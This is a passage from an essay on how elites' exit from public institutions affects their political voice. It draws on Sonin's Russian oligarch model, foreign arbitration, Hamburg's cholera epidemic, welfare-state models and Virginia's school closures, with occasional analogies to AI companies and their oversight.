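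In a more recent game-theoretic model by William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, a government takes something from a citizen, who can then leave, complain or put up with it. The government gives way only if the citizen would otherwise leave and the government would be worse off without her. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a critical review of this work, retells their example of the Wallenbergs, a family that controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to ask, because they knew it could take its money abroad. Some threats to leave are made openly, as they were before California's vote on a wealth tax, but the most effective ones may leave no public record.

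The rest of the population gains more from the power to leave when the institution that wins concessions also represents them. Silve's *Democratic spillovers* compares Europe with Latin America. Capital mobility led to lower taxes on capital and better protection of property in both, but democracy followed only where parliaments represented the owners of the more mobile assets. Latin American owners distrusted representative bodies, which would have been more democratic, and dealt with governments informally instead. AI developers' private access to the White House looks more like the Latin American pattern, although nobody has shown that a threat to leave secured it.

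By the 1970s, Hirschman, too, worried about the effects of mobile wealth. Montesquieu's merchants had been escaping arbitrary kings, whereas the owners Hirschman had in mind moved their money when a government tried to tax great privileges or share the gains from growth more evenly. By doing so, they could block reforms that most voters wanted. He thought moving money was less effective in the largest countries, whose capitalists have nowhere better to go, and he expected them to try to influence public opinion and policy instead.

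Defenders of exit can fairly reply that voice is unequal too. Martin's *Spillovers from Voice and Exit* compares voice to a status symbol, whose value depends on other people having less of it. When a senator spends an hour with one lobbyist, nobody else gets that hour. Exit is more like a telephone, which becomes more useful as other people get one. If a thousand businesses can change AI suppliers, the suppliers have to compete, and a small shop gets better terms without negotiating. On this view, the remedy for elite exit is to make it possible for everyone else to leave too.

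Ordinary users of AI have little power to leave. Stanger writes that they "have no exit and no voice". A person who has spent months teaching a system about her work can't take that history to a competitor, and the company can change its rules without asking her. Stanger would make the history portable, like a phone number that a customer keeps when she changes carrier. That would meet the first of Clark and the Golders' conditions, because users could really leave. Meeting the second would depend on how many did, since a company with hundreds of millions of users can ignore one departure but not ten million.

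People who cannot leave can sometimes still make themselves heard. Stanger describes how Taiwan's government, facing a flood of deepfake investment scams in 2024, recruited 447 citizens by text-message lottery to deliberate online about what platforms should do. Nearly nine in ten supported requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content, and within months Taiwan added rules on deepfakes to its anti-fraud law. The participants didn't have to threaten to leave Taiwan, because the government had asked for their opinion and could impose duties on the platforms.

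Portability would make AI companies more attentive to their customers, but many of the people AI oversight is supposed to protect are not customers. If criminals empty a pensioner's bank account using a model she has never heard of, she can't punish the developer by switching to another model.

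## Two further views: elites keep power after leaving, or cannot leave at all

According to a third view of exit, elites who leave a public service stay in politics, and their hostility does more harm than their silence would. The shippers who gave up on Nigeria's railway had little reason to keep arguing about it, but rich people who leave a public service often do. A man whose children attend private school still pays taxes for the state schools, so a cut in their budget saves him money without affecting his children. If he also funds election campaigns, he becomes a political opponent of the schools instead of a critic who wants them to improve.

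A fourth, more hopeful view is that rich people can't buy protection from every danger, and when they can't protect only themselves, they may pay to protect everybody.

### Why a rich owner might want weak courts

After privatisation in Russia, a handful of very rich owners, the oligarchs, blocked attempts to make property more secure. In the early 1990s, many people had expected the new owners of factories and oilfields to press the state to protect their property. Konstantin Sonin's *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (2002, journal version 2003) uses a model to explain the oligarchs' behaviour.

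In the model, each person divides her wealth between spending it now, investing it and buying private protection, which can mean guards, lawyers or a friendly official. If the state protects property fully, private protection is useless and nobody buys it. If the state protects property badly, private protection helps people keep their own capital and take some of other people's. Sonin uses θ for the weakness of public protection, with zero meaning that protection is complete. After people have taken capital from one another, each person's capital is proportional to her original wealth raised to the power 1 + θ. When θ is 1, someone who starts with twice her neighbour's wealth ends up with four times the neighbour's capital.

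The country gets poorer, because money spent on guards is not invested, but someone rich enough still gains. Suppose 99 people have 1 unit of wealth each and one person has 21. In a simple version of the model, people value the future as much as the present. If the state protects property fully, everyone invests half their wealth, and the rich person holds 10.5 of the country's 60 units of capital. If θ rises to 1, everyone invests a third of their wealth and spends another third on protection. Total capital falls to 40, but the rich person's holding rises to almost 33, while each other person's falls from 0.5 to about 0.07.

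Sonin proves that people below a single threshold of wealth want full public protection of property rights, while people above it want less protection the richer they are. If each person's vote counts equally, the decisive voter is below the threshold and property is secure. But if the political system favours the rich strongly enough, the country can get stuck with weak courts, high inequality and slow growth. Raising a tax on capital doesn't necessarily help, because a rich decision-maker may then want even weaker property rights to recover what the tax took.

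This is a stronger claim than Hirschman's about private schools. A family that pays school fees stops benefiting from good state schools, but it gains nothing when those schools get worse. Sonin's oligarchs did better as the public institution got worse. An AI company might be in a similar position over copyright if it could afford lawyers to guard its own secrets while weak rules let it train on the work of writers who couldn't afford to sue. This comparison extrapolates from owners who were fighting over oil and aluminium.

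The oligarchs also had to protect themselves from each other. In 1997, rival groups fought for a large stake in the telecommunications company Svyazinvest, using newspapers, television programmes and government officials. One of them, UNEXIM, announced during the fight that it was struggling for the rule of law. Sonin quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz as observing that oligarchs demanded the rule of law only when their influence over Russia's rulers was waning. If that is right, an elite may oppose a regulator only as long as its members expect to win without one.

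### Russian owners in foreign courts

In *The Escape from Institution-Building in a Globalized World*, the political scientists Sharafutdinova and Dawisha (2017) describe how Russian owners who did well out of weak law at home relied on other countries for the strong law they still needed. These owners moved money into foreign companies, offshore financial centres and property markets, wrote contracts under foreign law and took their disputes to foreign courts. Sharafutdinova and Dawisha call this "institutional arbitrage" and argue that it made owners less likely to organise for better institutions in Russia.

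This is the silence Hirschman described, but they also found something closer to the hostility Sonin described. In the political scientist Michael Allen's summary of their argument (*Unbundling the State*, 2022), Russian businesses had once lobbied for liberal legal reform, but when the state became more extortionate, relying on foreign courts was easier than organising together at home. Business elites could then profit from weak institutions in Russia and protect the profits with strong ones abroad, which gave them a reason to keep things as they were. A study of one country can't easily show whether the silence or the hostility mattered more.

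The exit from Russian law was large. *Can Regulatory Competition Improve Contracting Institutions?* (Kluge, 2017) reports a 2012 survey in which eleven big Russian law firms questioned 300 clients. Most of the businesses used foreign law for at least 90 per cent of their important transactions. Only 14 per cent gave foreign partners as a reason, while 67 per cent blamed impractical Russian law and 62 per cent blamed the courts. The law firms had an interest in a dramatic result, because they were losing work to foreign rivals and wanted the law changed.

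The connection with England could be slight. When the oligarch Boris Berezovsky sued Roman Abramovich in London, the connection was an agreement the two had made in a London hotel room. The Moscow Times (2015) quotes a London barrister's estimate that Russian and other Eastern European disputes made up 60 per cent of the London Commercial Court's work. That figure is hard to reconcile with the caseload data Kluge cites, in which Russians were the second-largest group of foreign litigants, after Americans. Some of the gap may be due to Russian owners who sued through companies in Cyprus or the British Virgin Islands.

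Kluge tested the claim that exit stops reform on two changes to Russian law, with different results. During the first, a rewriting of contract law, the eleven law firms formed a partnership, drafted their own version of the bill and published their survey in a business newspaper under the headline "10% sovereignty". President Putin repeated the figure in a speech to parliament. The final law included many of the English devices that clients had been going abroad for, such as escrow accounts, which hold a buyer's money until both sides have met agreed conditions. The clients' exit had produced voice from the law firms, because it cost them money and they were still in Russia to complain.

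The second change was to the courts. Anton Ivanov, the chairman of Russia's highest commercial court, had made all commercial courts publish their decisions and was opening their hearings to the public. His deputy had testified that a Kremlin official threatened her over a case. In June 2013 Putin announced a plan to abolish the court, and it closed in August 2014 despite objections from judges, scholars and business lawyers. Kluge concludes that competition from foreign law improves only the rules that don't threaten the leadership's control. The oligarchs might not have saved the court even if they had needed it, but the contrast suggests that the people to watch after an exit are those who lose money because of it and can't leave themselves.

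Other governments can also close a foreign exit. After sanctions on Russia, companies from Russia and its neighbours almost disappeared from one of the main London tribunals. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *LIDW 2023 London as a Hub for Russia Related Disputes* (2023) reports that their region's share of cases fell from 9 per cent in 2019 to 2.4 per cent by 2022. But Russian parties were moving disputes to Hong Kong and Singapore, so losing London didn't necessarily give them a new reason to care about Moscow's judges.

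### Treaties that let investors avoid local judges

Foreign investors can leave a country's courts while keeping their factories there. Many bilateral investment treaties let them take disputes with the host government to an international tribunal. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg (2005), in *International Substitutes for Domestic Institutions*, argued that such tribunals could weaken local courts by drawing away some of the people with the most reason to improve them. In a cross-country comparison, he found that countries with treaties providing for binding arbitration tended to have weaker legal institutions later. Allen calls the support for Ginsburg's argument moderate. Johnson and Sachs (2016), in *The outsized costs of ISDS*, go further, citing Ginsburg's paper as having shown that treaties weaken the rule of law.

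The causation behind a correlation like this can run the other way, since a government with failing courts has more need of a treaty to reassure investors. In *The International Investor Rights Regime*, Nathan Freeman found that governments that wanted foreign investment tended to liberalise their own rules first and sign treaties afterwards. That sequence fits neither explanation, so he regards treaties and domestic reform as complements.

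Catherine Rogers (2015), in *International Arbitration, Judicial Education, and Legal Elites*, went further and wrote that critics had no empirical evidence at all. She overlooked Ginsburg, but offered a plausible alternative, that local lawyers who work on international cases get used to better procedure and may bring higher standards home through training and legislation. In *Does International Arbitration Enfeeble or Enhance Local Legal Institutions?*, Rogers and Christopher Drahozal tested this by looking at national laws that protect private commercial arbitration. These laws were associated with better legal institutions afterwards, but only in countries that investors had already taken to arbitration.

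Allen doubts that the lawyers bring much back to their home countries. Public judges become private arbitrators far more often than the reverse, and when one Egyptian lawyer listed fifteen people fit to chair an important arbitration, none were Egyptian. Competition won't put pressure on the judges either, because they earn the same salary however many cases go elsewhere, a position much like that of the Nigerian railway's managers.

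Allen's own test covers countries that adopted the United Nations' model law on commercial arbitration, which more than 75 had done by 2020. The model law requires courts to enforce private awards and forbids them to check those awards for legal mistakes. Allen matched each adopting country with similar countries that had not adopted it, and compared how expert ratings of their legal institutions changed. In the 2022 draft, adopters with weak institutions scored 0.048 lower after five years, on a scale from 0 to 1, than they otherwise would have. This is a modest effect, about 15 per cent of a standard deviation, and much of it arose because the comparison countries improved while the adopters did not. Adopters that already had strong institutions showed no effect.

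In the version published in 2023, Allen traces the decline to the strength, predictability and independence of judges, and finds no link with corruption. Allen also finds that domestic firms used international arbitration more after their country adopted the law. Allen and Rogers disagree partly over method. Rogers and Drahozal's technique can give misleading results when countries adopt a law in different years. Allen's approach was designed to avoid that problem, so its result deserves more weight, though unmeasured differences between countries could still explain some of it.

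None of this evidence shows firms lobbying against courts, so it supports Hirschman's view that those who leave fall silent better than it supports the third view. Bodea and Ye (2015) argue that investment treaties have a harsher effect on those who stay. The treaties make it harder for a government to go back on its commitments to investors when citizens protest, and so make repression relatively more attractive. Data from 113 developing countries between 1981 and 2009 supported this argument, though the harm was smaller in democracies.

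The most useful of these findings for AI oversight may be that only weak institutions suffered. American courts are strong, but the agencies that supervise AI are new, and nobody knows whether those agencies would hold up as well if large companies stopped needing them.

### What wealthy Americans ask of government

Little of the evidence so far records what rich people themselves want. *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), by the political scientists Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright, reports a pilot survey that asked them. In 2011, interviewers questioned 83 people in the Chicago area, most of them roughly in the richest 1 per cent of Americans. The median respondent had about $7.5 million.

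These people remained active in politics. Almost all said they had voted in 2008, about two thirds had given money to political causes in the previous year, and about a fifth had helped collect money from others. Around half had contacted an elected official or an official's staff in the previous six months. Of those who said what the contact was about, 44 per cent described a fairly narrow economic interest of their own, such as help for a particular bank.

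They also wanted different things from the general public, as Page, Bartels and Seawright found by comparing their answers with national surveys:

| Policy | Wealthy respondents in favour | General public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government spends whatever is necessary for all children to have really good public schools | 35% | 87% |
| Minimum wage keeps every family with a full-time worker out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
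| Government sees to it that everyone who wants a job can find one | 19% | 68% |
| Government provides a decent standard of living for the unemployed | 23% | 50% |

With only 83 respondents, each figure for the wealthy could easily be ten points out, but the gap on schools is more than fifty points. A bigger weakness is that the survey doesn't separate rich people who have left public services from those who still use them. A millionaire whose daughter goes to the local high school might oppose higher school spending because he would pay much of the tax. On balance, the respondents did favour more spending on roads, bridges, airports and scientific research, perhaps because these are hard to buy for themselves, but Page, Bartels and Seawright didn't test that explanation.

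The survey is therefore good evidence that rich Americans keep talking to government, but weak evidence that leaving makes them hostile. It didn't cover AI. If the pattern holds for the owners of AI companies, they will keep talking to government whatever services they stop using, and they will want different things from it than most voters do.

### When the rich can't escape

The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan stated the fourth view most fully in *In Care of the State* (1988), a history of welfare, schooling and public health in Europe and the United States. He argued that the rich have often paid for collective provision because other people's misfortunes affect them too. In a nineteenth-century city, cholera could spread from a poor family to a banker's household, and hungry people might steal or riot.

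But a shared danger isn't enough to make anyone pay, because a banker whose neighbours fund a hospital for the poor is safer whether or not he contributes. Charity can solve this problem for a while if donors trust one another. De Swaan thought the lasting solution was usually for a city or state to tax everybody and run the service itself.

Urban water shows how the change could happen. Rich families first moved to separate districts and paid private companies for clean water. But a network of pipes gets cheaper per household as more houses join, and districts without drains still spread infection to their neighbours. Cities eventually required every house to connect. Private provision for the rich was the first stage of a public service, the opposite of what Reich and Lasch would lead us to expect.

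In later work on how elites think about poverty, de Swaan named three beliefs that elites must hold before they act together: that what happens to the poor affects them, that they share some responsibility for it, and that a workable remedy exists. These beliefs can be absent even where poverty is severe. When Naomi Hossain interviewed members of the Bangladeshi elite around 2000, she found that few saw the poor as a serious threat to their health or safety. De Swaan's theory is therefore about perceived danger, and elites can be wrong about how safe they are.

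### Cholera in Hamburg

Hamburg in 1892 should be an easy case for the theory. The city pumped unfiltered water from the river Elbe to rich and poor households alike, and cholera got into it. According to Richard Evans's *Death in Hamburg* (1987), the standard history, the disease killed about 8,600 people between August and October, roughly 13 in every thousand residents. Neighbouring Altona drew its water from the same river, below Hamburg's sewers, but filtered it through sand and had far fewer deaths. One block of flats on the Hamburg side of the boundary got its water from Altona, and its residents escaped the disease.

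Hamburg's rich drank the same water as the poor but faced less risk. Among taxpayers, death rates fell steeply with income, and the lowest income group died at roughly ten times the rate of the highest. Wealthy families could leave the city, and many were already away for the summer. Those who stayed had servants to boil water and clean the house, and didn't share lavatories with other households. A docker's family had little fuel to spare for boiling water and nowhere else to go.

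Hamburg could have filtered its water long before the epidemic. Politicians argued for most of the 1870s and 1880s about the cost and whether to install meters. Property owners resisted because much of the bill would fall on them, and the city's constitution let them alone elect a block of seats in the assembly. The city approved a filtration plant only in 1890. It was still under construction when the epidemic began, and opened in May 1893.

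De Swaan's three beliefs help explain the delay. Many of Hamburg's doctors doubted that filters would prevent cholera because they followed the chemist Max von Pettenkofer, who thought the disease depended on local soil conditions. The city had also gone almost twenty years without a major outbreak. Landlords therefore knew that filtration would cost them money, but had been told that its benefit was doubtful.

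After the epidemic, the city finished the filters ahead of schedule, strengthened its health administration, widened the right to vote in 1896 and passed a housing inspection law in 1898. Shared danger therefore led the rich to pay for common protection, as the fourth view predicts, but only after thousands of people had died, most of them poor. The national government had also put pressure on Hamburg by sending the bacteriologist Robert Koch to investigate.

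Money mattered as well as fear of infection. The authorities were slow to admit that cholera had arrived, partly because they knew quarantine would hurt the port. Once the news was out, other countries turned away Hamburg's ships and goods. A merchant could protect his family by boiling the water, but he couldn't protect his trade that way. An AI company's owners might likewise be able to protect themselves from an accident but still lose their business. The risk of that loss would give them a reason to support oversight, though in Hamburg the fear of losing trade first led the authorities to hide the danger.

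## Whether private substitutes reduce support for public spending

The Chicago survey couldn't distinguish rich people who had left public services from those who still used them. Another way to test whether exit turns people against public spending is to compare their support for services they can easily replace privately, such as pensions, with their support for services they can't. Political scientists have mostly made this comparison among ordinary voters.

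### Why benefits for everyone might be safer

Korpi and Palme (1998), in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality*, concluded that the more a country aims its benefits at the poor, the less it reduces poverty. If a pension budget were fixed, poor pensioners would get more when it all went to them than when everyone received a pension. But Korpi and Palme argued that the size of the budget depends on who benefits. A middle-class taxpayer who pays for pensions but doesn't receive one sides with the rich to keep them small, whereas she sides with the poor to keep them generous if she gets one too.

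Korpi and Palme compared 11 rich democracies, using data from around 1985. In *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"*, a review of later research, Gugushvili and Laenen (2021) explain that countries with more universal benefits spent more and had less poverty. But Korpi and Palme had no survey data to test whether middle-class people sided with the poor.

Later surveys support the conclusion better than the reasoning. Redistribution tends to be more popular in countries with universal benefits, but social classes disagree about it roughly as much there as elsewhere. Universal schemes may be popular because they have more recipients, or because people think they are fairer and harder to abuse. Popularity doesn't reliably protect them either. The Reagan and Thatcher governments cut some universal programmes harder than programmes for the poor, though a study of 18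 countries between 1990 and 2002 found that social insurance held up slightly better.

Korpi and Palme expected generous public benefits to leave people with little need for private ones. They said less about what happens when good private pensions and clinics become available anyway.

### A model with and without a private substitute

Busemeyer and Iversen, in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives* (2020), start with a country where only the state provides a service. Everyone pays the same share of income in tax, t, and everyone gets the same benefit. A person's income is y and the mean income is ȳ, so each person's benefit is worth tȳ. The number a measures how much people value the service compared with everything else they buy, and a = 1 means they value the two equally. A person's well-being is then

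ln[(1 − t)y] + a ln(tȳ)

and the tax rate that makes it as high as possible is

t* = a/(1 + a).

With a = 1, everyone wants a tax rate of 50 per cent. That figure is unrealistically high for a single service, but it matters less than the fact that the preferred rate doesn't depend on income, y. Someone on five times the mean income pays five times as much for the same benefit and still wants the same rate. This is because the model uses logarithms, so losing a tenth of her income hurts a surgeon as much as it hurts a cleaner, and because the surgeon has no other way to get the service. If people are more averse to risk than the logarithm implies, the rich want more public insurance than the poor do.

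Now suppose that people can also buy the service privately, and that each spends a share p of income on it. Let r = y/ȳ be a person's income relative to the mean. Well-being becomes

ln[(1 − t − p)y] + a ln(py + tȳ)

and the preferred tax rate becomes

t* = [a − p(a + r)]/(1 + a).

If a = 1 and p = 0.1, the preferred rate at mean income (r = 1) falls from 50 to 40 per cent, so private spending replaces the same amount of tax. At five times the mean, the preferred rate falls to 20 per cent, because a tenth of a large income buys a lot of private cover and leaves the surgeon with much less need for public cover.

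In reality people choose p for themselves, which makes the split much sharper. To get one more dollar of public benefit, someone on five times the mean income must pay five dollars in tax, because everyone else gets a dollar too. A private insurer would charge her one dollar. If she could choose both the tax rate and p, she would want no tax and would spend half her income on private cover. Someone on half the mean income pays only 50 cents for each dollar of public benefit, so he would still want a 50 per cent tax and no private cover. Support for the public scheme therefore drops sharply above the mean income instead of declining gradually.

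Cutting the tax also leads more people to buy private cover. With a = 1, people buy it when r is greater than t/(1 − t). At a tax rate of 50 per cent, everyone above the mean income buys private cover, and at 20 per cent, everyone above a quarter of the mean does.

The model has so far treated public and private cover as perfect substitutes, but hardly any company will insure people against becoming poor. Those most likely to need the money would be the keenest to sign up, and insured people might try less hard to stay out of poverty. A well-off person who might lose everything therefore still wants a public safety net. If π is the chance of becoming poor and a = 1, a person who buys private cover wants a tax of π/(2 − π) to pay for benefits that only the poor receive. If the chance of poverty is 10 per cent, the preferred tax is about 5 per cent, whatever the person's income.

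Where private substitutes exist, Korpi and Palme's prediction is reversed. Well-off people accept a small scheme for the poor because they can't buy that protection anywhere else, but they resist a large scheme for everyone because it makes them pay for something they would rather buy themselves.

This argument about taxes hardly applies to AI oversight. A surgeon could save a large part of her income if public pensions were abolished. An AI regulator costs each taxpayer very little, so a bank director who had bought excellent private defences against AI systems would save almost nothing by abolishing it. The owner of an AI company could gain far more, but the gain would come from lighter rules, which he would want whether or not he had stopped using public services.

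### Pensions and unemployment benefits in twenty countries

Busemeyer and Iversen tested the model on a 2006 survey that asked people in 20 rich countries whether their government should spend more or less in various areas. Around 19,500 answers were usable. Private pensions were common in many of these countries, while private unemployment insurance barely existed. If the model is right, aiming benefits at the poor should divide rich and poor over unemployment benefits but bring them closer together over pensions.

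The table gives the estimated share of people who wanted more spending.

| Benefit | How far the scheme favours the poor | Low-income respondents | High-income respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Less | 34% | 22% |
| Unemployment benefits | More | 35% | 15% |
| Pensions | Less | 66% | 45% |
| Pensions | More | 69% | 62% |

As the model predicts, the gap in support between rich and poor grows from about 12 points to 20 for unemployment benefits and shrinks from about 20 points to 6 for pensions, with most of the movement among the better-off. The pension result is less robust. When Busemeyer and Iversen allow for fixed differences between countries, the estimated effect shrinks by about two thirds and is only marginally significant.

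Pensions also differ from unemployment benefits in ways unrelated to private substitutes. Almost everyone expects to grow old, but few surgeons expect to spend years out of work. Busemeyer and Iversen therefore also looked at pensions alone, comparing countries where the state pays more than about 80 per cent of pension spending with those where it pays less.

This comparison gives the model less support. Among countries whose pensions do little to favour the poor, 71 per cent of low-income people and 52 per cent of high-income people wanted more public spending where the state dominated. Where private pensions were more important, the figures were 59 and 38 per cent. Support was about 13 points lower in both groups, so the gap between them hardly changed. If private pensions mainly gave the rich a way out, support should have been lower mostly among the rich. A separate analysis that kept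 the countries together, however, found that income mattered less to support where the state paid a larger share. With only nine countries in one group and eight in the other, neither result is very secure.

The data come from a single year, so they can't show whether anyone's views changed. The analysis uses each person's income but doesn't record whether that person had a private pension. Countries where people distrust the state may be both less supportive of public spending and quicker to encourage private pensions, so private pensions may not be the cause of the lower support. Busemeyer and Iversen also count the answer that spending should stay the same as a lack of support for more, though someone happy with a generous public pension might give that answer. Finally, the high-income group included at least a fifth of respondents, which makes it a very different population from the owners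 of AI companies.

Studies of single countries have had mixed results. Busemeyer and Iversen cite studies of Spain by Calzada and del Pino and of Sweden by Edlund, which found little evidence that private provision is self-reinforcing. Public provision remained widely popular in both countries. But they also cite Anna Bendz's finding that Swedes who had opted for private provision became more favourable to further privatisation. These results are compatible if only a minority leaves, because that minority's views can change without shifting public opinion as a whole. People can also want more private providers without wanting less public spending, since the state can pay a private school or clinic.

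Private pensions can even give a government a reason to expand public ones. Gugushvili and Laenen describe research by Margarita Gelepithis on countries such as Britain, Australia and New Zealand, where pensions aimed at the poor discouraged saving because savers risked losing benefits. Since the 1990s, these governments have repeatedly tried to extend pensions that don't depend on being poor.

### When rich and poor vote together

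Private substitutes may make the rich want less public spending, but the rich still need a majority to cut it. *Ends against the middle* (Epple and Romano, 1996) models how they might win one when voters choose the quality of a public service by majority and some of them can buy the service privately.

In a hypothetical town, five families vote on how much to spend per pupil. From poorest to richest, they want $4,000, $6,000, $8,000, $10,000 and $12,000. The poorest family wants the least because it needs the money for rent and food. With no private school, $8,000 wins because a majority prefers it to any other amount. Then a private school opens and the richest family moves its children there. That family now wants to spend as little as possible on the public school, so it votes with the two poorest families for $6,000 over $8,000, and the three of them outvote the two families in between.

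This depends on the richest family having wanted good public schools before it left. If richer families instead wanted less public spending because they paid more of the tax, the order of the five figures would be reversed. The richest family would already have been voting for the lowest budget, so its departure would change nothing. Epple and Romano's analysis covers both cases, and in the second the family with the middle income still decides the budget.

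The option to leave public schools can also make it hard for voters to settle on a school budget. A family might most want an excellent public school, then a cheap one that it doesn't use, and last an expensive but mediocre one. If enough families feel this way, every budget may lose a vote against some other budget.

In the invented town, the family that leaves is a fifth of the electorate. Billionaires are a tiny fraction of any real electorate, so their leaving barely affects a vote of this kind. To weaken a public service, they would have to use lobbying or campaign money, as in the third view of exit.

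It also matters whether people replace a public service or add to it. Epple and Romano, in *Public Provision of Private Goods* (1996), found that when people can top up a public service with private purchases, a majority prefers that arrangement to a purely public or purely private one, and total spending on the service is higher. Parents who use an AI tutor instead of the local school have left the public service, but parents whose child attends the school and practises with the tutor in the evening still want the school to be good.

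When some pupils move to private schools, more public money can at first be left for each pupil who stays. If 100 of a district's 1,000 children go private and their parents keep paying the same tax, the district can spend 11 per cent more on each remaining child. Spending per pupil falls only if the parents who left, or politicians who no longer fear them, then cut the budget by more than a tenth. A simple comparison of districts can't show whether this happens, because poorly funded schools also drive families away.

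### The county that closed its schools

The order of events is clear in Prince Edward County, a poor rural part of Virginia with about 14,000 people. In 1951, 456 Black students walked out of their high school to protest conditions there. The county's school property was worth $817 per white pupil and $194 per Black pupil, according to *Prince Edward County* (Peeples, 1963), a working paper for the US Commission on Civil Rights. The students' lawsuit became one of the cases in which the Supreme Court declared segregated schools unconstitutional in 1954.

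In 1959, when a federal court ordered the county to admit Black students to the white high school, its board of supervisors refused to levy any school taxes, rejected a $780,600 school budget and closed every public school. A private foundation opened an academy for white children, which had 1,446 pupils in its first year. Most Black children in the county had no formal schooling until 1963.

The white families had left the public schools but still received public money. State and county grants in 1960–61 came to $225 for each younger pupil at the academy and $250 for each high school pupil, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Griffin v. County School Board of Prince Edward County (Va.)* (Black, 1964). The county also gave tax credits for donations to private schools. Peeples puts the year's total at about $250,000, not far short of the roughly $305,000 it had cost to run the foundation's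 schools the year before. A federal judge stopped the payments in 1961 for as long as the public schools stayed closed.

In May 1964 the Supreme Court held that the county had closed its schools for "one reason, and one reason only", which was to keep white and Black children apart. It said the lower court could require the county supervisors to levy taxes to reopen the schools, and the schools reopened that year.

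White leaders were hostile to integrated schools before white families left the public schools. In 1955, four years before the academy opened, white residents told the supervisors that they wouldn't support taxes for integrated schools. The supervisors then cut the school budget from a proposed $685,940 to the legal minimum of $150,000, hours after a Supreme Court ruling on desegregation. Racism therefore explains both why white families left and why the supervisors cut off the money. The academy made the closure bearable for the people who ordered it, since otherwise their own children would have had no school either.

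A cheap private substitute was not enough by itself to make Virginia's counties close their public schools. From 1960, children anywhere in the state could get a state grant towards private school fees, yet every county but one kept its public schools open.

Peeples argued that money mattered too, because prosperous whites wanted to avoid paying to educate Black children and poor white ones. Private school was certainly hard on poor white families. A soldier with three children at the academy received a bill for $720, a sixth of his yearly pay, and had to borrow from a bank even after the foundation gave him a scholarship. But Peeples also reports a common belief that the foundation was trying to enrol every white child it could, so that none would be tempted by an integrated public school. If that was true, saving money on poor children was probably not the main aim.

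The decision came from a small group, which Peeples describes as three men at the top and about fifteen lieutenants, who controlled much of the local economy and press. All but one member of the school board wanted the schools to stay open. White people who publicly supported keeping them open risked losing customers or jobs, and most of the board eventually resigned after harassment. Local businessmen believed that the closure had cost the county between one and five million dollars in trade over four years, but most would say so only in confidence. Their continued stake in the public schools did little to help the schools while speaking up was dangerous.

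The years after 1964 are a better guide to the ordinary effects of exit, because white families were again paying taxes for open schools that most of them didn't use. UPI's *Segregation survives in county that fought school integration* (1983) reported that most white students still attended the private academy. Decades after the reopening, dozens of parents and teachers went to a supervisors' meeting to ask for more school money, according to Youth Today. One woman, whose children had attended the public schools in the 1970s, said people often called this pleading "a rite of spring". The parents and teachers had come expecting to fail, but nobody at the meeting spoke against raising property taxes. Racism and rural poverty could explain much of the shortage, so no one can say how much of it came from private schooling.

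## Whether people who leave public services fall silent

Hirschman expected people who leave a service to stop speaking up for it. This is hard to test because those who leave differ from those who stay. Private-school parents, for example, tend to be richer, and richer people vote more wherever their children go to school. One solution is to study a case where chance decided who left.

### A lottery for private school places

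In 2008, the Azim Premji Foundation, an Indian education charity, ran a voucher lottery in five districts of Andhra Pradesh, a large southern state. Families could enter if their village had a recognised private school, and winners could send a child to a private primary school for four years. *The Lessons Private Schools Teach* (Davies 2023) surveyed 1,202 of the households five years later. About two thirds of them had won the lottery.

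Davies had expected the winners to take less part in politics. Earlier research supported this expectation, including a study by Jaimie Bleck in Mali, which found that parents with children in government schools were more politically active than other parents. But those parents were not randomly assigned to schools, so the schools may not have caused the difference.

The Indian winners were about as politically active as the losers on most measures, which ranged from voting to canvassing for a party. Davies (2017), an earlier draft of the same paper, reports that about a third of all respondents had attended a political meeting in the past year and 14 per cent had canvassed. Winners scored slightly higher than losers on a combined measure of party activity, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and could easily be chance. About 96 per cent of respondents said they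 had voted in village elections, so turnout had plenty of room to fall if leaving the public school had put people off politics.

Winners did change their opinions, scoring between 0.1 and 0.25 standard deviations higher than losers on an index of preference for private services. Part of that gap arises because the index counts children still at private school. A question about food provides better evidence. Surveyors asked how much cash a family would accept each month instead of its subsidised rations, and winners would accept about 240 rupees less than losers, a difference of roughly 15 per cent. Rations have nothing to do with schools, so the winners seem to have become more comfortable with private provision in general. But they were no keener than losers on private-sector jobs.

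Davies found no evidence that the private schools were better than the government ones, and attributed the change to familiarity. One woman who lost the lottery feared that private schools would abandon her village once they found they couldn't make a profit there. Winners had watched a private school operate for years and had more faith that it would stay.

The lottery is good evidence, but it tested only a mild form of exit. After five years, only about half the winners' children were still in private schools, and 21 per cent of the losers' children had got into a private school without a voucher. The effect of attending private school could therefore be larger than the gap between winners and losers. The families also still depended on the state for much else. Government teachers help to run elections and the census, and 79 per cent of respondents had seen them monitoring a vote.

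The survey is also weaker evidence on Hirschman's argument than it first seems. Davies measured activity in parties, elections and village associations, whereas Hirschman was worried about parents who stop putting pressure on a school once they have left it. A mother could vote as before and never again complain about the government school's absent teacher. Because Davies surveyed only villages where some families had received vouchers, the results can't show what happens to a village when many of its most active parents leave the government school at once.

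### Going private in Britain

Survey evidence from Britain matches the lottery result on voting. In *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (2008), the political scientists Dowding and John analysed answers from 4,067 people on a panel run by the polling company YouGov. About a fifth had private health insurance. Using private health care or private schools did not predict whether people voted, after allowing for characteristics such as age, income and education. It also did not predict how much they complained about public services.

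A survey taken after people have gone private is weaker evidence than a lottery. Unusually outspoken people might be the first to go private, and leaving might then make them about as quiet as everyone else. In that case the survey would find no difference between private patients and the rest, even though leaving had made them quieter.

Dowding and John also looked at people who wanted to leave but couldn't afford to. They asked respondents whether they would buy private health insurance if their income rose by £1,000 a year. Those who said yes were more likely to have complained about public services. Parents who would have chosen private school with another £20,000 a year also complained slightly more, but the correlation was only about 0.06.

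*Voice and choice in health care in England* (Dowding and John, 2011) used all five years of a survey to study the National Health Service. Unhappy patients were more likely both to complain and to plan on going private, and those who couldn't go private were likely to complain. These patterns didn't depend on how well connected people were in their communities.

Dowding and John's 2012 book on the panel, *Exits, Voices and Social Investment*, distinguishes three forms of exit (moving away, going private and switching between public providers) and three forms of voice (complaining, voting and collective action such as protest). Richard Simmons, a social policy lecturer who reviewed the book, thought the data confirmed that these distinctions matter, but noted that some of the book's conclusions rest on fairly small variations.

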